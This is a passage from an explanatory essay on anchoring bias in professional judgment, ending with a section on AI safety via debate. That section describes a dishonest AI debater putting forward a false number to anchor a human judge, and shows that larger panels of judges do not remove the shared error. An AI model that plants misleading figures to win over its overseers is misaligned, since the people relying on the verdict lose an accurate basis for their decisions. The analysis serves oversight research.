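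The average estimate was 23 per cent after the low anchor and 53 per cent after the high one. The anchoring index is (53 − 23) / (90 − 1) = 0.34, close to the figures for the wheel of fortune and the German trial judges. The researchers did not tell the doctors that the anchors were arbitrary, so a few may have taken 90 per cent as a hint that the case was serious, although the case notes were much better evidence than the wording of a question.

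Brewer and colleagues also tested whether doctors would do better if they had to answer for their estimates. Some questionnaires asked for a written justification and included a warning that a patients' group would review the answers and might contact the doctor. Doctors evidently noticed, since only about half as many replied to that version. Yet the estimates of doctors given high and low anchors differed by 33 points with the warning and 29 without it.

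The treatment choices did not follow the anchors. The researchers scored each doctor's plan as waiting (1), testing (2), or giving drugs or admitting the patient to hospital (3). Doctors who gave higher estimates tended to choose more aggressive plans (correlation 0.33). The anchor's correlation with the estimates was 0.51, so if the anchor had affected the plans through the estimates, its correlation with the plans should have been about 0.51 × 0.33 = 0.17. It was −0.01, with a margin of error of about 0.15 either way, which narrowly rules out a correlation of 0.17 but not a weaker one.

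A similar experiment with HIV-positive patients had the same outcome. Their average estimate of the chance that a partner would catch the virus after a condom broke was 43 per cent after an anchor of 1 per cent and 64 per cent after an anchor of 90 per cent. The advice they would give the partner hardly differed.

One reason may be that the same action makes sense at very different probabilities. An embolism is dangerous enough that a doctor should order a scan whether the chance is 23 or 53 per cent. Of the 174 doctors in the analysis, 112 chose testing as their most aggressive step. If so, anchors would affect a choice only when they pushed the estimate past the point where the best action changes. A case nearer that point might have given a different result.

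Alternatively, the anchor may have changed the number the doctors wrote down but not how ill they thought the patient was. Scale distortion predicts this, and Brewer and colleagues favour a version of that explanation. They found that among doctors who gave the same estimate, those who had seen the low anchor chose more aggressive treatment plans. This is probably because a doctor who wrote 40 per cent after considering 1 per cent was more worried than one who wrote 40 per cent after considering 90 per cent.

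The researchers also accept that anxious doctors may both give higher estimates and treat more, which would make estimates look more closely tied to treatment than they are. In that case, the expected correlation of 0.17 would be too high, and the lack of an effect on treatment would be less surprising.

What doctors read first can affect their choices. In *Cognitive Biases Can Influence Doctors' Decisions*, an interview about emergency departments, a researcher describes patients who all had congestive heart failure. Doctors were less likely to test for a pulmonary embolism when the check-in note mentioned the heart failure, although the mention was not associated with the patient's chance of having an embolism. The note contained a diagnosis rather than a number, and because it suggested another explanation for the symptoms, it could change what the doctor looked for. An irrelevant percentage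 may not do that.

Even if anchors affect only estimates, they can do harm when someone else acts on the estimate. Brewer and colleagues point out that a doctor might tell a patient the distorted probability and let the patient decide.

### Auditors

Auditors have to judge how likely it is that a company's accounts are wrong. Joyce and Biddle (1981), in *Anchoring and adjustment in probabilistic inference in auditing*, ran experiments to test whether auditors make such judgments in line with probability theory. Collins, in *Heuristics in corporate decision making*, summarises the best-known one. Joyce and Biddle asked some auditors whether significant fraud by executives occurred in more or less than 10 of every 1,000 firms audited by the big accounting firms, and asked others whether it occurred in more or less than 200. Both groups then estimated the rate. The first group's estimates were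 about a third as high as the second's.

A threefold difference can still give a low index, depending on how high the estimates were. If the auditors who considered 200 gave an average of 60, for example, the others gave about 20, and the index would be (60 − 20) / (200 − 10) = 0.21. The index makes the effect look small because 200 is an extreme anchor for a rare event. For an auditor deciding how hard to look for fraud, the ratio is probably the better guide.

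In *Judgment and Decision Making*, Bazerman reports using an adapted version of the question in class. Students' answers after the low anchor were about half those after the high one, and most students said the anchor had not affected them. The auditors were not obviously better than the students, but the comparison does not show that they were worse, because the two groups answered at different times and after different news about corporate fraud.

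The question also differs from ordinary auditing, since an auditor examines one company and does not normally estimate a national fraud rate. Mccune (2017) describes a more realistic task used by Nate Newton and his colleagues at the University of Missouri, in which practising auditors estimated the costs of a fire at a fictional company. All the auditors received the same range of possible costs, along with some estimates from the company. For one group, those estimates clustered near the total that management preferred, and for the other they were spread more evenly over the range. The researchers concluded that management can influence and mislead auditors in this way.

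A company's own estimates may be informative anchors, so an auditor is not always wrong to move towards them. The auditor errs by overlooking that management chose which estimates to show. Several similar figures can look like separate pieces of evidence when they all come from one source with a stake in the result.

Newer work suggests that knowing about anchoring might help auditors resist it. *Anchoring and adjustment effects on audit judgments* (2021) describes an experiment on 85 auditors in Switzerland. They came from more than ten leading firms, according to HSLU, the university where the research began as a master's thesis. The anchors influenced the auditors, but had less effect on those who already knew about anchoring. The tasks were simple and the sample small, and auditors who have heard of anchoring may be better trained in other ways. Warnings did not reduce anchoring in the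 early laboratory experiments, so this finding needs a test in which researchers teach a randomly chosen group of auditors about the bias.

*Archival Evidence on Bias in Auditors' Assessment of Client Risk* reports signs of anchoring in audit records after controlling for the clients' actual risk. The study has the same weakness as studies of court files, because an auditor may know about risks that the records omit.

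### Car experts and reasons against the anchor

In 1999, Chapman and Johnson tested a remedy much like the one Plous proposes for house prices. They prompted people to think about how an item differed from the anchor, which reduced the anchoring effect. Prompting them to think about similarities made no difference, presumably because they were already thinking about those. Prompts about differences also worked when the anchors were completely random.

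Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, asked car mechanics and dealers to estimate the value of a used car after hearing either a high or a low price. Although valuing cars was part of their work, the experts gave higher estimates after hearing the high price. The effect was much weaker when the researchers first asked them for reasons why the price might be wrong.

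Asking for reasons against a suggested price should reduce anchoring particularly well in experts. A mechanic can list worn parts or a recent repair, while a layperson may run out of reasons after one or two. But the request also hints that whoever is asking doubts the price, and an expert might move away from it to be agreeable. Researchers could check this by asking some experts for reasons in favour of the price and others for reasons against it. If the request works mainly as a hint, asking for reasons in favour should strengthen the anchoring effect.

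The experts already knew reasons against the price, but apparently did not use them until somebody asked. That would explain why knowledge alone does not protect people from anchors. According to *What have I just done?*, a paper on how people judge their own recent behaviour, Englich (2008) found no evidence that people who knew more about German cars were less susceptible to anchors when estimating car prices. Chapman and Johnson even found that anchoring was stronger when people had first listed an item's features, as selective accessibility predicts.

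### Financial professionals

Investment forecasts are the main case in which professionals seem to have done much better than novices. Kaustia, Alho and Puttonen (2008), in *How Much Does Expertise Reduce Behavioral Biases?*, asked financial professionals and students to estimate long-term returns on shares. The anchors influenced the students strongly and the professionals much less.

Financial professionals estimating share returns have an advantage that trial judges and doctors lack, because there is a long published record of average returns and they know roughly what the average is. The selective accessibility and insufficient adjustment theories both predict a weak anchoring effect for people who know the usual figure that well.

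The result may therefore be a poor guide to how the same people would handle a question with no familiar answer, such as the value of a new company. A small anchoring effect also does not mean that the forecasts were good. If everyone repeats the historical average and future returns turn out lower, all the forecasts will be too high, however little the anchor influenced them.

### Paintings that came to auction twice

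Art auctions provide data on what people pay, not just the opinions collected in experiments. Buyers, sellers and auctioneers generally know a painting's last sale price, which could act as an anchor. But that price is also evidence of quality. If a painting sold for a lot because it is unusually beautiful, it should sell for a lot again, even though no list of its features would record that beauty.

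Economists have separated the two by using changes in the market between sales. They first predicted each painting's price from its artist, size, date and other features, plus the general level of art prices at the time. They then fitted an equation in which all prices are logarithms, so that effects are proportional:

price now = μ × predicted price now + λ × (last price − predicted price now) + ξ × (last price − predicted price at the last sale)

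The term with ξ accounts for hidden quality, since a painting that sold for more than predicted last time probably has some quality missing from the records. The term with λ measures anchoring. If the market never moved, the two terms would be identical and the method could not separate anchoring from hidden quality.

Suppose two identical paintings come up for sale today. One last sold during a boom, for 10 per cent more than the other, and each sold for exactly the price predicted from market conditions at the time. Their hidden quality is therefore the same, and the boom doesn't affect what either is worth now, so a buyer should pay the same for both. In sales of Impressionist and modern art in London and New York between 1980 and 1990, however, the anchoring effect (λ) was between 0.63 and 0.85, which means that the painting from the boom would fetch roughly 6 to 8.5 per cent more.

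The effect was weaker for contemporary art at Christie's in London. λ was 0.12, which is indistinguishable from zero, among all 34 paintings that sold twice, but 0.50 among the 22 that sold again within three and a half years. Buyers may remember recent prices better, or give them more weight.

These samples are small (only 76 repeat sales of Impressionist and modern paintings), and the method assumes that the predictions track the market accurately. If one season's sales included unusually good paintings, the estimated market level would be too high, and an ordinary painting sold that season would fetch less than predicted, as if its old price were holding it down. But this problem should be worst for contemporary art, where a single sale often determined the estimate for half a year, and the anchoring effect was smaller there overall.

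The auction houses' experts also gave estimates that moved with past prices. Their published low estimates had a λ of 0.68 to 0.81 for Impressionist and modern art and 0.29 to 0.73 for contemporary art. This need not be a mistake, because part of their job is to predict what bidders will pay. If bidders follow the last price, a good forecast should too. The experts' estimates were also not biased compared with the final prices.

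Sellers don't seem to have caused the effect on their own. If they alone had held to old prices, paintings with high previous prices would have failed to sell more often, and there was no sign of that. The bidders included private collectors as well as dealers, so the results cannot show how much of the effect came from professional buyers. Competition also corrected the error less than it seems to for houses, perhaps because paintings, unlike houses, have no close equivalents to compare.

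### Does feedback explain the differences?

Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, argue that the quality of expert intuition depends on how predictable the setting is and on the chance to learn from it. Professionals who soon find out whether their estimates were right might therefore resist anchors better. The studies compared below used different tasks, anchors and measures, so the comparison is an inference, and the descriptions of feedback are rough judgments about each job.

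| Profession | Estimate | How professionals learn the answer | Effect of the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family doctors | Chance of an embolism | Within days if they order a scan, but only as yes or no | Index of 0.34 |
| Auditors | Rate of executive fraud | Seldom, since much fraud stays hidden | Threefold difference in estimates |
| Car experts | Value of a used car | Within weeks, as a price | Clear, but much weaker after giving reasons against the anchor |
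| Financial professionals | Long-term return on shares | After many years, with a lot of chance involved | Much smaller than for students |
| Auction-house experts | Price of a painting | At the sale, as a price | λ of 0.29 to 0.81, possibly a sound forecast |

The speed of feedback in these professions poorly matches how well their members resist anchors. Financial professionals wait longest to learn whether they were right, yet seem to resist best. Car experts soon learn what a car sells for, as estate agents do with houses, but anchors influenced both groups. Auditors and trial judges fit the idea that feedback helps people resist anchors, because they get little feedback and anchors influenced them strongly, but those cases alone can't show that the lack of feedback is the reason.

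Feedback may help less than it appears to because it often reveals little about the particular error. A doctor who estimates a 53 per cent chance of a clot and then learns that the patient has none cannot tell from this that 23 per cent would have been a better estimate. That would take a record of many estimates and outcomes, which few doctors keep. At an auction house, if a painting's last price raises both the expert's estimate and the bids, the sale will confirm the estimate, and the expert will have no reason to stop following old prices.

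The financial professionals' advantage fits better with knowing a familiar reference figure than with learning from their own forecasts. The evidence for this is one comparison between professionals and students, who also differ in age, experience and probably interest in the question. A better test would ask the same professionals some questions that have a familiar published average and some that don't. For instance, doctors could estimate how common a disease is among patients of a certain age, and then how likely it is in one puzzling patient.

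## Whether expertise reduces the effect

Financial professionals resisted anchors much better than students did, but trial judges and law students moved about equally far towards a prosecutor's demand. The difference is hard to explain from single experiments, because most are small and they use different tasks and anchors. Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, can estimate how much expertise reduces the effect on average. Experiments that teach people something before showing them an anchor can identify which part of expertise helps.

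### The legal experiments combined

Bystranowski and colleagues combined 29 studies of legal decisions, with 8,549 participants. They counted 2,177 participants as legal professionals, and the rest were lay people, many of them acting as mock jurors.

Their average effects (0.58 against no anchor and 0.91 between high and low anchors) are probably too high, because small experiments with weak results are less likely to be published. The researchers corrected for this with a method called trim and fill. Chance should scatter the results of small experiments widely but evenly on both sides of the average. If weak results seem to be missing, the method estimates how many, adds them and recalculates the average. It added 14 results for each design, which lowered the averages by about a third, to 0.40 and 0.62.

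The correction is only a rough guide. Small experiments may have found stronger effects because, for example, they used more uncertain cases, and then no results would be missing. Bystranowski and colleagues warn that these methods work poorly when the true effect differs between experiments, and they attribute 56 per cent of the variation between results in one design, and 68 per cent in the other, to real differences rather than chance. Still, both corrected averages are well above zero.

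The table compares lay people with professionals, before correction for publication bias. The margins of error come from the intervals the researchers give for each group.

| Comparison | Lay people (d) | Legal professionals (d) | Difference | Margin of error on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor against no anchor | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.29 either way |
| High anchor against low anchor | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.42 either way |

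The anchors moved professionals slightly less than non-professionals in both designs, but neither difference is statistically significant. Each comparison had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if expertise removed about two-thirds of the effect. If expertise halved the effect, each had about a 40 per cent chance of missing it. The results rule out near-total protection but are consistent with either a large benefit or none.

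The two groups also judged different cases. Most of the professionals' results in the high-against-low design come from the German sentencing experiments, where the typical anchor was a prosecutor's demand. Mock jurors more often saw a claimant's demand for damages, which had the largest effect of any kind of anchor (1.20, against 0.79 for prosecutors' demands). Lay people may therefore look more susceptible than they are. But if professionals agree more with one another, d exaggerates how far their judgments moved. The professional group also includes 244 law students and some judicial trainees, so it is a poor measure of the effect of long experience.

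An earlier meta-analysis of negotiation experiments, Orr and Guthrie's *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation*, also found a smaller effect among professionals that was not statistically significant. Similar results in the two fields make a small benefit more likely, but don't show which part of being a professional produces it.

### What a few results can show about counter-anchors

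The legal meta-analysis has contradictory results on counter-anchors. In experiments with a control group, the average effect was 0.63 without a counter-anchor and 0.40 with one, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.05). In experiments that compared high and low anchors, the effect was larger with a counter-anchor (1.18) than without one (0.84).

The second result provides almost no evidence because it rests on only ten effects, and the interval around 1.18 runs from 0.18 to 2.18. A comparison that imprecise could reliably detect only a difference of about 1.5 or more, which is larger than the anchoring effect itself. The more encouraging result rests on eight effects, so it could also easily change with a few more experiments.

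Even these counts overstate the amount of evidence, because some effects share participants. If an experiment compares three anchored groups with one control group, and the control group happens to contain jurors who tend to give unusually low awards, all three effects will be too large for the same reason. The researchers used a statistical method that allows for this overlap, but three related results are still less informative than three separate experiments.

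Their suggestion that several prominent numbers in a case limit anchoring has even less evidence behind it. Only two effects came from such cases, and they averaged 0.66, with an interval that just includes zero.

The meta-analysis also bears on whether the German experiments depended on their comparative questions. In experiments with a control group, the average effect was 0.59 with a comparative question and 0.58 without one. In experiments without a control group, it was 1.06 with the question and 0.78 without, a difference that may be due to chance (p = 0.11). So people follow numbers even when they aren't asked to compare them with the right answer. But the number in a legal experiment is usually a demand or a legal limit, which participants would probably consider without being asked.

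### Random numbers in the wider research

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* is a much larger meta-analysis, covering 2,601 effects from many fields. The average effect is 0.825 in Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d adjusted for small samples, and it remains large after corrections for publication bias. Almost 94 per cent of the variation between results reflects real differences, so the average is a poor guide to the effect in a particular setting.

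Numbers had a smaller effect or none at all when they were random, when people saw them without having to consider them, or when they measured something else, such as a height shown before a question about width. On this evidence, the effect of 0.80 among the German lawyers who rolled dice is either an overestimate or the result of an unusual procedure, in which the lawyers had to treat the number as a prosecutor's demand.

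In experiments with a control group, the legal meta-analysis found little difference between irrelevant anchors (0.52) and relevant ones (0.59). But its irrelevant anchors included inadmissible evidence and awards on television, which people may have reasons to believe, so it does not test the effect of random numbers.

Comparisons between published experiments can also mislead. Across the 2,601 effects, anchors appear to have less influence when researchers pay for accuracy or say whether the anchor is too high or too low. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* reports a preregistered test of such factors in a single study with 1,968 participants. Payment and information about direction made little or no difference, but anchors had weaker effects when they were less informative or came with techniques for reducing the bias. Experiments that pay people probably differ from those that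 don't in other ways, such as their topics or anchors. The same problem affects any comparison between experiments on professionals and experiments on lay people.

The evidence on knowledge from these large projects is suggestive but incomplete. An earlier version of the big meta-analysis, *50 Years of Anchoring*, listed knowledge among the conditions that weaken the effect. The summary of the published version omits it, perhaps because the analysis changed or the list was shortened. In the metastudy, people who felt they knew more about a subject moved less towards the anchor. But participants rated their own knowledge and the researchers did not assign it, so confident people may differ from others in ways unrelated to knowledge. A smaller meta-analysis of 84 effects found instead that people with relevant knowledge moved more.

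### Different kinds of expertise

Findings on whether expertise reduces anchoring conflict partly because "expertise" can mean several things. A trial judge with 15 years on the bench has legal training and experience, but may seldom learn whether a sentence was right and may not know what other courts impose for the same offence. A student who has just read a table of typical sentences knows the likely range but lacks the judge's training and experience. Comparisons of professionals with lay people mix general training, years in the job, feedback and knowledge of the range, although each might affect anchoring differently.

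In an early study, Wilson and colleagues (1996) found that people who knew more about a subject moved less towards anchors. The researchers measured knowledge with a single question, so it is unclear what the more knowledgeable people knew.

Smith, Windschitl and Bruchmann (2013), in *Knowledge matters*, tested in four ways whether knowledge reduces anchoring. People with more knowledge showed smaller effects, both when they rated their own knowledge and when the researchers measured it. Americans and Indians tended to be influenced less by anchors on questions about their own country than on questions about the other. General intelligence can't easily explain this, because neither group did better on both sets of questions. In a further study, the same people followed anchors less on subjects they knew better. Finally, the effect shrank when the researchers gave people information to increase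 their knowledge, which is the strongest evidence that knowledge itself was responsible.

A later pair of experiments separated knowing roughly what range a set of numbers falls in, such as the populations of large European countries, from knowing how the items rank. Someone can know that Germany has more people than France, for example, with no idea of either figure.

In one experiment, 52 students had two minutes to study a list of 12 African countries. Half the groups saw populations on their list and the other half saw capital cities. The students then judged whether various countries had more or fewer than 2 million or 150 million people, with a note that these figures were arbitrary, and estimated the populations. The estimates of those who had studied populations moved much less towards the anchors, and the benefit was about as large for countries that had not been on their list. These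 students had gained a sense of the range of populations, so their estimates for the new countries were closer to the right size, but they ranked those countries by population no better than the other students did.

The other experiment, with 106 students, tested this directly and used less extreme anchors (8 million and 70 million). Some students saw each country with its population. Others saw the countries and the populations as two unmatched lists, so they learned the range but not which figure belonged to which country. A third group saw the countries in order of population without figures, and the rest saw capital cities. The estimates of both groups that saw figures moved less towards the anchors than those of the group that saw only the order. Seeing the order reduced the effect no more than seeing the capitals.

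The students had seen the figures only minutes earlier, so the lists may have worked as competing numbers fresh in their minds rather than as lasting knowledge. The results for Americans and Indians lessen this concern, because people had presumably known about their own country for years.

### Why knowing the range helps

The benefit of knowing the range fits the theory of insufficient adjustment, which predicts a smaller anchoring effect when the range of plausible answers is narrower. *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects* reports 11 preregistered experiments with 3,552 adults on the link between uncertainty and anchoring. People perceive large quantities less precisely than small ones, so they find a wider range of answers plausible. Anchors had larger effects as the quantities grew, whether people were counting dots or pricing hotels and doughnuts.

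Other researchers have trained people during the experiment instead of recruiting experts. In *Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully*, Mayer and her co-authors describe two preregistered experiments with 567 participants in total, some of whom received training before a task that involved estimating by eye. The trained participants moved less towards anchors than the others. Whether the anchor was relevant made no clear difference. Mayer and her co-authors conclude that the results fit both scale distortion and the version of insufficient adjustment in which people have a range of plausible values. Because the researchers decided who got the training, age and talent can't explain the result, as they might when comparing bankers with students. But the training was brief, and estimating by eye is simpler than sentencing someone.

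These experiments may explain why long practice protects some professionals and not others. Financial professionals know the range in which returns on shares usually fall. A trial judge may be very good at deciding which of two crimes is worse and still have only a vague idea of how many months either deserves. That would fit how widely the German judges' sentences varied for the same rape case. If judges mainly know how crimes rank in seriousness, the experiment on African countries suggests that this knowledge won't protect them from anchors.

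Estate agents are a harder case because they know local prices well. But an agent who knows what houses in Tucson usually cost can still find a wide range of prices plausible for any one house. The asking prices in that experiment were within 12 per cent of the official appraisal, so the agents may have found all of them plausible. Expertise should help most against a number well outside the range an expert considers possible, and least against one inside it. Experts could therefore seem to resist anchoring in an experiment with extreme anchors and still be influenced by a moderately wrong figure.

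*What have I just done?* reports that anchors affected people's judgments of their own recent behaviour as much as their judgments of other people's. This seems to contradict the idea that knowledge protects against anchoring, since people know their own behaviour better than anyone else does. One explanation is that people seldom count what they do, so they remember the events without ever having known how many there were.

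Practice can reduce the effect of anchors by teaching people the range of plausible values. Mussweiler and Englich (2003) found that anchors had less influence on people with more experience of prices in the currency concerned. Years in a job should therefore help if professionals regularly see the right numbers in their work, but much less if they mostly see other people's demands and their own past decisions.

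### More confidence, but no less anchoring

Experienced lawyers in the 2005 sentencing experiment were more confident than inexperienced ones, but their sentences moved just as far towards the prosecutor's demand. Englich and Soder (2009) found the same pattern in *Moody experts*, when they tested whether mood affects experts and novices differently.

Their experts were junior lawyers who had recently finished their degrees and had a little experience of acting as judges. The novices were students of other subjects. All 163 participants read the shoplifting case from the dice study, then spent about ten minutes describing a happy or sad event from their own lives. They saw a prosecutor's demand for three or nine months on probation and a defence demand for one month, said whether each was too high or too low, and chose a sentence. These are the average sentences in months:

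| Participants | Mood | Demand of 3 months | Demand of 9 months | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior lawyers | Happy | 5.42 | 8.60 | 0.53 |
| Junior lawyers | Sad | 4.85 | 7.44 | 0.43 |
| Other students | Happy | 5.02 | 5.28 | 0.04 |
| Other students | Sad | 3.07 | 6.19 | 0.52 |

The junior lawyers followed the demand in either mood, while the other students followed it only when sad. Averaged over both moods, the higher demand added 2.9 months to the lawyers' sentences and 1.7 months to the students'. That difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that legal training reduced the effect. The lawyers were also much more certain of their sentences, averaging 6.4 on a nine-point scale against 4.8 for the students.

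Englich and Soder attribute the results to selective accessibility. Happy people think less thoroughly, so they recall fewer facts that fit the anchor. Experts process information in their own field efficiently whatever their mood, so they recall those facts anyway.

They repeated the test with 120 students, asking about the rent of a room in a student hall, a familiar topic, and the height of the Brandenburg Gate, an unfamiliar one. Mood again mattered only for the unfamiliar topic. The students also spent longer considering the anchor for the Gate when they were sad, as the explanation predicts.

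The evidence that mood changes anchoring only in people without expertise is weak. In both experiments, this result barely reached statistical significance, with p just under 0.05. An effect that experiments of this size could easily detect would usually give much smaller values. The participants who were meant to be sad rated their mood at about the middle of the scale, so the experiments compared happy people with people in a neutral mood. And if thinking less thoroughly weakened anchoring, distracting people should weaken it too, but in the large metastudy, extra mental load made anchoring stronger.

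The results on confidence are easier to believe because Englich and her colleagues found the same pattern in several experiments. Legal training and practice seem to make people more confident in the sentences they choose, but no less influenced by a number they have just seen.

### Can anyone pick out resistant people?

If some people naturally resist anchors, an organisation could test candidates and choose the most resistant. Researchers have looked for links between susceptibility to anchoring and intelligence, personality and other traits, with contradictory results.

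One reason may be that the tests don't measure resistance consistently. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, collected data from 41 studies in which 9,825 people each answered several anchoring questions. If susceptibility is a stable trait, people who follow the anchor on one question should tend to follow it on the others, but the average correlation between questions was 0.126, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The researchers tried four ways of scoring susceptibility, and none was much more reliable.

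A longer test would be more reliable, because chance errors on single questions partly cancel out. The standard formula for the reliability of a test is

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of questions and r is the average correlation between them. The typical study asked six questions, which gives 6 × 0.126 / (1 + 5 × 0.126) = 0.46. If someone took two such tests with different questions, the scores would agree only loosely. Reaching a reliability of 0.8, a common standard for useful tests, would take about 28 questions.

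But even a reliable test of susceptibility to anchoring may measure something else. Röseler and colleagues found that where people's scores were consistent, the scores usually also reflected how high their estimates were in general. Someone who overestimates everything will seem to follow high anchors and resist low ones, regardless of whether the anchors affect them. The highest correlation, 0.93, came from a study in which people priced three hotels at once after seeing the same anchor, which is close to asking one question three times.

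Another type of experiment does give reliable scores. People make an estimate, hear someone else's advice and then revise their estimate, and some consistently move further than others. But these scores measure willingness to take advice, which is often sensible, and people's own first estimates may also act as anchors.

People can differ in how vulnerable they are to particular anchors even when individuals show low consistency across questions. The studies mostly combined unrelated questions, such as the top speed of a cat and the year someone invented the telephone. If resistance depends on knowing the range of the quantity in question, a person will resist on some subjects and not on others, and the correlations will be low. That would fit the finding by Smith and colleagues that individuals' estimates moved less on subjects they knew better.

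Testing candidates' knowledge of the relevant numbers may therefore work better than testing their general resistance to anchors. The experiments on African countries offer some support, because students whose estimates were more accurate also followed the anchors less. But the researchers measured accuracy from the same estimates that the anchors had influenced, so the two measures were bound to be partly related. A fair test would use one set of questions without anchors to measure knowledge and a different set with anchors to measure resistance.

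## AI debate: numbers put forward by a debater

Knowing the usual range of a quantity seems to protect people from anchors better than legal training or years in a job. But researchers designed AI debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge, for questions where the judge lacks that kind of knowledge.

### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on tasks that people can't check directly. Two debaters each state an answer to a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. One debater wins only if the other loses, and each learns from the judge's decisions to win more often. After training, developers can use the answers without running the debate.

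The method depends on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". In one example, two debaters are asked where someone should go on holiday, and one says Alaska while the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The traveller might not have thought of either point but can easily assess both. Irving and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether lying is harder than refuting a lie for a given kind of question.

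They also describe how a debate could settle a question about a quantity without the judge estimating anything. Their example is counting prime numbers. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 100, and a dishonest debater says 28 instead of 25. It must then split its total between the numbers below 50 and the rest, say 15 and 13. Its opponent knows the upper half has only 10 primes and challenges the 13, so the debater has to split that figure in turn. After about seven rounds, the dispute comes down to a single number, such as 91. The judge checks whether 91 is prime, finds that it is 7 × 13, and rules against the debater who said 28.

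The false total can't act as an anchor, because the judge never has to estimate the total. But few important questions can be broken into parts this neatly. Irving and colleagues note that a similar method for checking long simulations works only if the simulations involve no chance. The risk that a new drug will harm people or that software will fail depends on uncertain evidence, so at some point the debate judge has to weigh a figure instead of checking it.

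### How a number could change the verdict

Researchers could ask a debate judge for a quantity, a probability or a choice between two answers. An anchor can directly shift the judge's estimate of a quantity, such as the cost of a repair, much as it can shift an estate agent's valuation of a house. It can shift a probability in the same way. When the judge only has to choose, a number matters if it changes the judge's beliefs enough to change the choice. The family doctors' estimates of a patient's risk followed the anchors but their treatment choices did not, so asking for a choice may give some protection against anchoring.

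Whether an anchor changes a decision depends on how close the estimate would otherwise be to the decision threshold. Suppose two AI systems debate whether a company should release a piece of software, and the company will hold it back if the risk of a serious failure is above 30 per cent. The true risk is 20 per cent, and judges who hear a debater claim 20 per cent also estimate 20 per cent on average. Other judges hear the debater claim 60 per cent instead. If the anchoring index is 0.36, as it was for the wheel of fortune, their average estimate will be 0.36 × (60 − 20) = 14.4 points higher, at about 34 per cent, and the company will wrongly hold the software back. If its limit were 50 per cent, the same shift would not change the decision.

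The index of 0.36 comes from other tasks, so it is only a rough guide to debate. The effect could be smaller there because the judge knows the debater wants to win and may discount its figures, or larger because the judge may have no idea what a reasonable risk would be.

Some of the shift could also be reasonable. If debaters expect their opponents to expose false figures, they have a reason to give true ones, so a number the opponent leaves unchallenged is informative. The shift is clearly a mistake if the number still influences the judge after the opponent has refuted it.

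### Why more debate judges don't solve the problem

Averaging the estimates of many debate judges is an obvious precaution, and it works well against random differences between them. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes extreme variation between judges in asylum and immigration cases, even though courts had assigned the cases randomly. Averaging several judges' views would make such decisions depend much less on luck.

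But if every judge has heard the same number, their errors all tend to go in the same direction, and averaging leaves the shared error in place. In the software example, suppose that individual estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard deviation of the average of 25 independent judges is 15 / √25 = 3 points. These are the chances that the estimate ends up above the company's limit of 30 per cent:

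| Risk that the debater claims | One debate judge | Average of 25 debate judges |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 25 per cent | Under 0.1 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 62 per cent | 93 per cent |

The larger panel almost eliminates mistakes when the debater is honest, but it makes the wrong decision more likely when the debater is dishonest, because it removes the random differences that would sometimes have led a single judge to the right answer.

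Panels of AI judges have a related problem, since different models often make the same mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three models judged 89.61 per cent of answers correctly, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single model. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), one, three and five copies of a small model had accuracies of 46.3, 47.5 and 48.2 per cent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the median verdict of three language models repeated the same wrong answer in 82 of the 83 cases where a specialised grading system was confidently wrong. None of these tests included a planted anchor, which would add another shared error.

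### Experiments with debate judges

The largest recent experiment with human judges gives debate some support. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people who were not experts in the subjects under debate, which were little-known scientific and technological developments. Each person chose which of two statements was true and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read a debate between two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Other participants talked to a single AI that argued for one of the answers, an arrangement known as consultancy. The researchers also tested groups of judges who voted, and models as judges:

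| Debate judges | What they experienced | Right before | Right after | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| People | Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Groups of people | Debate, then a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |

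The gain from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent probably overstates the benefit. By design, about half the participants started with a mistaken belief about the subject, and anyone who guesses between two statements is right half the time. A group that starts at 41 per cent would therefore tend to improve even by guessing again, while the consultancy group, which started at 51 per cent, would not. The researchers also say the benefit carried over to related questions, but a p-value of 1.0 provides no evidence for that.

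The weighted vote did best, which suggests that panels help when people make different mistakes. But when groups of similar AI judges discussed the question, minorities with the right answer gave it up more often than minorities with the wrong answer corrected theirs.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate (a gain of 6.9 per cent), while consultancy slightly reduced their accuracy. Models given the profiles and beliefs of particular kinds of people were more accurate than human judges, at 78.5 per cent against 70.1 per cent. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) used weak models to decide whether a stronger model's answer was correct, with or without a critic's argument. It cites research in which debate worked better than the other methods tested for supervising stronger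 systems, but every method became less successful as the gap in ability grew.

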